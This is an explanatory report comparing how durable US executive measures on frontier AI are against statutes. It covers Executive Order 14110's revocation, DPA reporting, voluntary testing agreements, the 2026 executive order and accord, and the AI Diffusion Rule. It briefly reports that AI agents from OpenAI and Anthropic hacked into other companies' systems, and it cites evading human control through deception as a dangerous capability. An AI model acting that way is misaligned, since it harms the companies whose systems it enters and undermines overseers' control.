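# How durable executive rules on frontier AI are, compared with statutes

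## Legal forms of federal AI obligations and how each can be undone

The U.S. federal government can place duties on developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) in two ways. Congress can pass a statute written for AI, or the president and federal agencies can use powers that Congress granted in older statutes for other purposes, such as supplying the armed forces or controlling exports. Federal policy has so far relied on these existing powers and on voluntary cooperation, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research arm.

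How a federal AI obligation can be undone depends largely on its legal form. A president can cancel some executive obligations with a signature, while others take an agency months of procedure to undo. Repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. Seven forms matter for AI: the executive order, the final rule, the interim final rule, the order to one company, guidance, the voluntary agreement and the statute.

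### Where an executive duty gets its force

Presidents have no general power to make law for private companies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that a presidential directive has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A duty on a private AI developer will nearly always need delegated power. Usually, Congress delegates a power by statute, the president directs an agency such as the Commerce Department to use it, and the agency writes the rule or sends the letter that binds the company. Some statutes delegate directly to an agency head, who can then act without a presidential order.

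Courts check whether the president and agencies have stayed within the powers Congress delegated. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a presidential ban on entry from certain countries because the immigration statute gave the president broad discretion. In 1996, a federal appeals court struck down an executive order that barred federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced striking workers. Richards notes that presidents generally get more leeway on national security and foreign affairs than on purely domestic questions.

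### Executive orders

An executive order is a signed, written directive from the president, usually addressed to federal officials. It does not expire when the president who signed it leaves office, but any later president can revoke it by signing a new order, for any reason and without consulting the other branches. Richards gives the example of an April 1992 order in which President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush brought the requirement back in February 2001, and Barack Obama removed it again in January 2009. Each of the three acted within a month of taking office. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, on 20 January 2025.

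Revoking an executive order does not by itself repeal the rules that agencies have made under it. When Obama revoked two Bush orders about the rulemaking process, he used the same order to direct agencies to rescind the rules and guidelines implementing them. Congress can nullify an order that rests on delegated power, but only by statute, and a president who supports the order can veto the bill.

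### Final rules and notice and comment

A final rule is a regulation that an agency issues under delegated power. It binds companies and courts as a statute does, and it stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until the agency amends the code. Agencies usually make these rules through notice and comment, a procedure from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes how agencies issue rules. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and names the statute that authorises it. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency reviews the comments, may revise the proposal, and publishes the final rule with its reasons and its replies to the comments. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after that,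 or 60 days for a "major" rule, which includes any rule with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. A White House office reviews the proposed and final versions of significant rules before the agency publishes them.

Rescission, an agency's repeal of its own rule, takes the same steps as issuing one. This is why outgoing administrations hurry to finish "midnight" rules in their last months. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* points out that a new administration with different priorities must still go through notice and comment to repeal them. Even a fast repeal takes two or three months from proposal to effect, and drafting, review and replies to comments usually make the process much longer. Courts can also vacate a repeal that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority, violates the Constitution or skips a required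 procedure, so a department that repeals a testing rule has to give reasons that will survive judicial review.

Congress can also remove a rule by passing an ordinary statute or a joint resolution of disapproval under the Congressional Review Act. It can also attach a condition to a spending bill. For example, the stopgap spending law of September 2026 stops a White House budget office rule on federal financial assistance from taking effect before 11 December, even if the office has already finalised it (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

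### Interim final rules

An interim final rule takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. An agency can normally issue one only if it finds "good cause", meaning that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Rules on military or foreign affairs functions don't need this finding because they are exempt from notice and comment.

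Agencies often use this route. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, covered 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 without proposing them first. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. They nearly always asked for comments afterwards.

The Administrative Procedure Act does not make an interim final rule lapse if the agency never replaces it, so the word "interim" is slightly misleading. The AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 export rule on advanced chips and model weights, was an interim final rule. To undo such a rule, the agency must issue another rule, with public notice and comment unless an exception also covers the repeal.

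### Orders to one company

Some powers let an agency bind a single company directly. The main example for AI is the is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a proposal or comment period, and the department can lift it just as quickly with another letter. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

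Such orders are harder for Congress to cancel than general rules. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* explains that the act excludes "rules of particular applicability", meaning those aimed at named parties. To cancel one against the administration's wishes, Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute.

### Guidance and voluntary agreements

Guidance is an agency's statement of how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. Agencies can issue it without notice and comment and withdraw it the same way. It is not binding on its own, but companies often follow it because it shows what the agency is likely to enforce. Congress can disapprove guidance too, sometimes years after it was issued. In May 2018, it overturned a March 2013 consumer finance bulletin on car loans.

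A voluntary agreement depends on the company's consent. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order binds the agencies that run the review, but companies may decline. A company can therefore stop cooperating, and the government can end the arrangement by closing the programme. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers stay out.

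### Statutes and the Senate's 60 votes

A statute is a law that Congress itself enacts. A member introduces a bill, a committee usually examines it, and both the House and the Senate must pass the same text by majority vote. The president then signs or vetoes it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

The filibuster is a further obstacle in the Senate. It lets senators prolong debate on most bills, and ending debate takes three-fifths of the full Senate, or 60 of 100 senators. A bill with 55 supporters can therefore fail without reaching a final vote. The threshold does not apply to certain budget bills, or to disapproval resolutions during the period when the Congressional Review Act's fast-track procedure is available.

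Congress can move quickly when it has to, but few bills have a deadline like that of the September stopgap, which kept the government funded. The stopgap passed the Senate 90–6 on 8 August and the House 370–48 on 1 September, and became law the next day.

Repealing a statute takes another statute, so the Senate's 60-vote threshold makes an AI law hard to repeal as well as hard to pass. A president cannot revoke it, and an agency cannot repeal it by rule, but courts can strike it down if it conflicts with the Constitution. Some statutes have a sunset clause, which sets an expiry date. Supporters of such a law need 60 votes to renew it, so opponents can end it by blocking renewal until it expires.

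### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 has a sunset clause, which ends the provisions it covers on a set date unless Congress renews them. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defence requires it. Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand supply. Title VII contains general provisions, including the power to demand information from companies. Executive Order 14110 used that power to require reports from AI developers.

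Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress keeps extending it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections outside the sunset clause, and the power to collect information is not among them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. In 1953 Congress renewed only three of the original seven titles, permanently dropping several powers, including those to requisition property and to set wages and prices.

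A bill to renew the DPA for five years is pending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The bill would also limit the use of Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. In the meantime, Congress extended the current law by ten weeks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft section of the stopgap, does this in one sentence that replaces 30 September 2026 with 11 December 2026.

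### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018, lets the executive branch restrict and require licences for exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department administers the detailed regulations, and Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a law firm's analysis, calls the act their permanent statutory authority. The act has no renewal date, so opponents cannot make it lapse by blocking renewal. It also carried over the rules and orders already in force under the previous export regime. Under the U.S. Code, these remain in effect until modified, superseded, set aside or revoked.

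The power to control exports is permanent, but the rules made under it are comparatively easy to change. With narrow exceptions, the U.S. Code exempts functions under the export control act from the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment requirement and its provisions for judicial review. The Commerce Department often invites comments anyway. But repealing an export rule is largely free of the main procedural requirement that slows the repeal of an ordinary rule, and opponents largely lack the usual route for suing over the repeal. An AI duty in the export regulations therefore has a more secure legal basis than one under the Defense Production Act, but that basis does little to stop a later administration from removing the duty.

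### Formal and operative survival

A duty can also lose its practical effect while its text stays in place, if the agency stops enforcing it. Suppose the Commerce Department issues a final rule requiring developers to test new frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and to file the results before release. Two years later, a new secretary announces that the department will bring no cases under the rule while it reconsiders it. The testing duty remains in the regulations, but the government takes no action against a developer that skips the tests.

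The rule in this invented case survives formally, since its text is still law. Its operative survival, meaning that officials enforce the duty or companies obey it, is in doubt. Enforcement has stopped, but some developers may keep testing because a later secretary could withdraw the announcement. The secretary's statement is a non-enforcement policy, which often takes the form of guidance. An administration can thus use guidance, one of the easiest instruments to issue, to suspend a rule, one of the hardest to repeal. An obligation can also survive operatively but not formally, as when a president revokes an order and companies continue the practice it required.

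### Four questions for comparing reversals

Reversals of these legal forms differ in who must act, what steps they require and how long they take. The decision may belong to the president alone, an agency head, a court, or majorities in both chambers of Congress with the president's signature. A new executive order needs little beyond a signature, whereas rescinding an agency rule may require a proposal, public comments and reasons that satisfy a judge. A reversal can take legal effect long after it is announced, and companies may change their behaviour when they hear the announcement.

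A president can generally reinstate a revoked executive order by signing the old text again, as early as the first day in office, provided the underlying power still exists. An agency that wants a rescinded rule back must usually go through rulemaking again. If Congress disapproved the rule, the reissue bar forbids the agency from issuing it in "substantially the same form" unless a new law authorises it. If Congress has repealed a statute or let a sunset clause run out, supporters must again find 60 votes in the Senate.

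## The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and what outlived it

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, so it was in force for a little under fifteen months. Most of it instructed federal agencies to write guidelines, study risks and build testing tools. Only section 4.2 imposed a binding requirement on the companies that develop frontier AI. The revocation ended that requirement but left in place the legal power behind it and the agreements under which some companies let the government test their models.

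### What section 4.2 required

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) did not bind any company directly. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a general-purpose AI model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

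These companies had to describe their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to disclose who held the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, and how they kept those weights secure. They had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and describe the safety measures they had taken. Until the government published testing guidance, the requirement to report results covered any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not let the government delay or block a release.

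Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

Dangerous abilities are hard to measure before a model exists, so the order set numerical thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The reporting duty covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The duty also covered computing clusters housed in one data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, though real training runs are less efficient. In 2024 the department judged that the model threshold was above all or virtually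 all models then in use, so the duty mainly concerned future models.

Section 4.2 also dealt with foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services. That part relied on emergency economic powers and only required the Commerce Department to propose rules.

### The legal basis and the case against it

The reporting duty rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary or appropriate to administer the act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Executive Order 13603 of March 2012 had already delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

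The bureau explained its reasoning in a proposed rule in September 2024. Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. It also had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

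Mehra (2025), in the Mercatus Center brief *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that this stretched the act too far. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broad, but points out that information collected under it must serve the act's purpose of making critical goods and services available for national defence. Past presidents used the act for goods such as weapons, minerals and ventilators, whereas AI was not in short supply. Mehra also suggests that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant them.

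The argument is weaker against section 4.2 than against the order as a whole. Mehra's examples of aims unrelated to defence, such as preventing discrimination and job losses, come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and the tests it lists concern weapons and cyberattacks. But a permanent reporting duty is harder to defend as an industry study than a single survey. No court settled the matter before the revocation. Mehra also thinks a president could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities through an order focused on specific foreign threats, which would let a later administration bring back part of the duty.

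### The reporting rule that Commerce did not finish

The bureau sent a mandatory survey to AI companies on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. By September it had received initial responses from major developers and computing providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The survey was a single round of questions, but the order required information "on an ongoing basis".

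On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed to make reporting regular. A company would notify the bureau each quarter if it planned, within six months, to start a training run above 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster above the threshold. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and 14 days to correct any incomplete answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

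The proposal also raised the network speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey. The bureau expected the rule to cover zero to 15 companies, all large, and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as unfinalised, based on a mid-November copy. The rule is also not among the department's actions in the *Regulatory Reform Report*, a federal list of regulatory and deregulatory actions completed in the 2025 fiscal year. That list might not include an unannounced withdrawal, so the proposal's formal status is unclear, but a proposed rule is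 not binding either way.

The delay made the duty much easier to remove. The bureau took more than ten months to propose the rule, leaving about four months to finish it before the change of president. A final rule would have outlasted Executive Order 14110, because its authority would have come from the Defense Production Act itself. The new administration would have had to repeal it or stop enforcing it.

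### The revocation and the reviews that followed

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden-era actions. Executive Order 14110 takes up one line of that list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank (Federal Register, 2025). The opening section of Executive Order 14148 criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

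Section 3 of the new order required the directors of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review what agencies had already done under the revoked orders and take steps to rescind, replace or amend those actions where appropriate.

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set up a separate review for AI. The president's advisers on science, AI and national security were to review all agency actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that hindered American dominance in AI. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. If they could not finish immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed. An agency could therefore relieve companies of a duty while the rule imposing it was still in force.

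Neither order changed the power to demand information. Executive Order 14148 expressly preserves agencies' statutory authority, and Trump left the 2012 delegation to the Commerce Department in place. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, an order of 8 September 2026, amends that delegation, but only on energy. As long as the act is in force, a Commerce Secretary could probably send out a new survey without a new AI order. The bureau had planned to run its quarterly reporting under a general paperwork approval that already covered its industry surveys.

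### Expiry dates in the Defense Production Act

The act's sunset clause covers section 705, but it did not immediately threaten Executive Order 14110. While the order was in force, the relevant provisions were due to expire on 30 September 2025, eight months after the order was revoked.

If Trump had kept the order, the Commerce Department would still have had no clear authority to demand new reports when the Defense Production Act lapsed in autumn 2025. After that, its authority would have depended on a series of short extensions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law that revived the act after the lapse lasted only until 30 January 2026. In December 2025 the annual defence authorisation act moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap later extended it by ten weeks.

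A president can sometimes work around a lapse in the Defense Production Act. Mehra notes that when the act expired in 1990, George H. W. Bush reproduced some of its provisions by executive order during the Gulf War. That order had to draw on other powers, and a president who wanted reports from AI developers during a lapse would also need another statute that allowed them.

### What ended, what changed and what survived

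The duty to report under section 4.2 ended on 20 January 2025, along with any instructions that agencies had not yet carried out. But many of the order's instructions were one-off tasks with deadlines, which agencies had already finished. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (26 July 2024) reported that agencies had completed every task due within 270 days. The results included guidelines for developing safe AI and a plan for testing tools at the Department of Energy. A later administration could withdraw the guidelines or stop funding the tools, but it would have to do each separately.

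The administration replaced the rules for the government's own use of AI. Executive Order 14179 gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda, M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI and M-24-18 on how they buy it. The office issued their replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, on 3 April 2025. The new memoranda put more weight on rapid adoption but kept some of the old requirements, including that each agency have a chief AI officer and test high-impact AI before using it.

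The 10^26 threshold also survived, because state legislators in California and New York adopted it in their own AI laws.

The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation under another name. The Commerce Department had set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology shortly after Biden signed the order. In June 2025, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and competitiveness.

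### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The agreements did not rest on section 4.2 of the order, so its revocation created no legal problem for them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company.

CAISI continued and expanded the arrangement. In 2026, it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course increasing oversight of AI*. The association, which represents heads of human resources, said the new measures match much of what the administration had rescinded.

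That comparison is fair for the subject matter but not for the legal force. Section 4.2 required companies to report on their models, while the agreements let government staff examine models only with a company's consent. The terms have also changed since 2024. The practice of giving a Commerce Department office early access to new models has lasted, and it now involves five companies instead of two.

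Voluntary safety commitments that predated the order also outlasted it. Seven companies made them to the Biden White House in July 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth company to sign a year later. The commitments included security testing, partly by independent experts, but O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press in 2023 that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Executive Order 14148 does not mention the commitments, and Trump had no need to revoke them because they created no legal duties.

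### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed his own order on frontier AI, Executive Order 14409 (published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The order is mainly about cyberattacks, and directs agencies to strengthen their own systems and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can share information about software vulnerabilities and fix them. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to build a system for reviewing new AI models.

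Under the system, agencies use classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities to set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a given model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can request this assessment while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of early access. The two can also jointly choose which trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it next.

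Every step is voluntary for the developer. Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit covers only what section 3 authorises, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Executive Order 14110, but does not name them. It may mean that both orders call for ways to measure dangerous cyber capabilities, direct agencies to use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems, and aim to give the government early information about powerful models. But Biden's order used computation to determine which models companies had to report on, covering several kinds of risk, while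 Trump's uses classified tests of cyber ability to determine which models are covered by voluntary access. Officials could learn more from access to a model than from a company's written report, but only if the company agrees to grant access.

### The framework of August 2026

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the administration had finalised it and would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

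This secrecy makes the framework's durability hard to judge, because the government could raise its classified threshold until few models qualified, and outsiders might not notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for partners.

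A programme like the clearinghouse can also decline for lack of money, even if no one revokes the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury, which leads work on the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funds for it for fiscal year 2027.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

The administration added another voluntary arrangement in the autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

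The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it.

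Trump called the accord "morally binding", which does not mean it is legally binding. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the document mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

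### Do voluntary arrangements last longer?

The binding reporting duty did not survive the change of president, while the voluntary testing agreements did and later grew. This is weak evidence that voluntary arrangements are more durable than binding ones, because it compares a handful of them with a single binding duty, which the Commerce Department never turned into a permanent rule. A final rule or a statute might have lasted much longer.

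The voluntary arrangements also survived partly because they bind no one. A president who wants to lighten the burden on AI companies gains little by cancelling an agreement that companies can leave freely. If OpenAI had refused to share a model in February 2025, it would have broken no reporting rule, and the agreement could have stayed on the books. The survival of such an agreement is therefore weak evidence that it still has any effect. Better evidence would be a company delaying or changing a release at real cost because of what government testers found, but the public record of the testing is too thin to show how often that happens, if at all.

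It is also hard to tell how much of the companies' cooperation is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions together amount to a licensing system, and that the June order to Anthropic showed companies the programme was not very voluntary. If it is right, some of the cooperation since then depends on the government's export control powers and could fade if a later administration seemed unwilling to use them. But fear of export controls cannot explain all of the cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements almost two years before that order, and neither is known to have withdrawn in the seventeen months between the revocation and June 2026, when no federal reporting duty was in force.

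The safety pledges have a weaker record than the testing agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta promised Biden some independent testing in 2023 and promised Trump independent audits in 2026. The 2023 pledges were still formally in place, but they had not produced a system of outside audits the government could rely on when AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems.

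## The AI Diffusion Rule: unenforced in May 2025, repealed in November 2026

The Biden administration never finished its reporting rule for AI developers, but in its last week it issued a broader rule on frontier AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and added a new control on model weights. It took effect on 13 January 2025 as an interim final rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it removed most of the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule was formally in effect for 22 months, but the government never enforced it.

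### The controls on chips

The bureau had restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to other countries. But Chinese companies were still buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The bureau also worried that models trained in large foreign data centres could be stolen or misused. It responded by requiring licences worldwide, with looser rules for buyers it considered low-risk.

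The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. The licence requirement covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and some less powerful but densely built ones. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800.

Companies based in the United States or 18 allied places, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could generally receive chips within that group without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Strict controls stayed in place for China and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo.

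Each buyer in the rest of the world could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. Larger orders needed a licence and counted against a national allocation of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) for 2025 to 2027. The US government could double the allocation for a country that promised to protect the chips.

Data centre companies could get more computing power by becoming "validated end users", which meant accepting detailed security requirements. A validated company from outside the allied group could install 633 million TPP in each country in early 2025, rising to about 5.1 billion in 2027. The bureau chose these figures to keep such companies about 12 months behind the computing power needed to train the most advanced models.

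Validated companies from the allied group could build more widely, but could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. Validated American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of AI models, but it exempted models with public weights and many transfers within the allied group. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Executive Order 14110 used for reporting.

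The control restricted where a developer could store its weights, but not access to the model through apps or programming interfaces. An American developer could serve customers in Brazil from a data centre in Virginia, but would need a licence to copy a covered model's weights to a Brazilian company's servers. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that the bureau also claimed jurisdiction over some weights produced abroad, which developers had trained on chips made with U.S. technology.

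### Why companies had until 15 May

The rule took effect in January, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication. They had until 15 January 2026 to meet some requirements for validated data centres. The bureau said it was imposing new worldwide requirements on a fast-moving industry and wanted companies to have time to study the rule and comment before they had to comply. The comment period also ended on 15 May.

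The 120-day delay left the decision about enforcement to the Trump administration, because Biden left office five days after the rule was published. The delay made the rule easier to accept, but it also meant that few companies had a stake in keeping it. If companies had been required to comply at once, some would already have applied for licences or validated status under the new system, and ending it suddenly would have disrupted more business.

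### The announcement of 13 May 2025

Two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department issued a press release headed "Department of Commerce Announces Rescission". According to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a note by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the bureau promised to publish a notice rescinding the rule, tell its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future".

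Only the instruction to officials had any immediate effect. The press release created a non-enforcement policy but did not amend the regulations, and GAO describes it as announcing a "planned rescission".

Many accounts nevertheless treat May 2025 as the rule's legal end. AGORA's database entry, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, called the rule "now defunct" before the repeal. The press release's heading and confusion between the effective and compliance dates contributed to this mistake. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote that the rule "was to have taken effect May 15", when it had been in effect since January. An update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* more accurately said that the bureau had "initiated" a rescission.

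### Eighteen months on the books

After the announcement, companies were still legally required to comply with the rule, but the government had promised not to enforce it. Some advisers treated the rule as finished, while the law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

The risk was that a later administration might take a different view. Federal law generally gives the government five years to seek civil penalties, so a company that shipped chips without a required licence in June 2025 could face a case until June 2030, more than a year into the next presidential term. The company would have a strong defence, because courts are reluctant to punish people for relying on an official assurance. But a cautious company might still have preferred not to rely on that defence.

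It was also unclear how much of the regulations the non-enforcement policy covered. In November 2023 the bureau had begun requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any company that was based, or had a parent company, in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips were going somewhere else, such as a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, the bureau issued guidance confirming that this requirement was still fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

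The confusion probably arose because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the section containing the older chip controls, extending them from a list of restricted countries to the whole world. The non-enforcement policy suspended the new requirement in practice but did not bring back the old wording, so exporters had to work out which parts of the worldwide requirement reflected older duties that the bureau still intended to enforce. A formal repeal would have settled this by restoring the earlier text.

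The bureau kept changing other chip rules while the Diffusion Rule went unenforced. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) amended three parts of the export regulations that the Diffusion Rule had also changed, but did not repeal the rule.

The federal regulatory agenda for spring 2025 listed the repeal as a planned action that would rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and put a simpler framework in its place. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that the bureau sent a final rule to carry out the repeal to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. The bureau withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to the same site's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

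### The repeal of 19 November 2026

The repeal came in a rule that tightened chip controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says observers expected Congress to look closely at the administration's handling of chip diversion to China.

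The bureau announced the rule on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Unusually, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November (91 FR 74970, RIN 0694-AK50) and took effect the same day. Like the rule it repealed, it was an interim final rule, and the public had 60 days to comment after it took effect.

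The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule", according to its summary. The bureau adds that the government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule and that the new regulatory changes "formalize the rescission" announced in May 2025. The May announcement therefore did not itself repeal the rule, because the regulations still had to be rescinded in 2026.

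The Diffusion Rule already required a licence for these chips everywhere, so a new requirement for a few named countries would have made little sense while the worldwide one remained. This may explain why the department repealed the rule when it issued a stricter one, after an attempt at a simpler framework had failed.

### What the department restored, added and dropped

Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule restored the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries that raise security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, including China and much of the Middle East and Central Asia. The rule also added a requirement for five countries where the bureau saw a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files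 reports.

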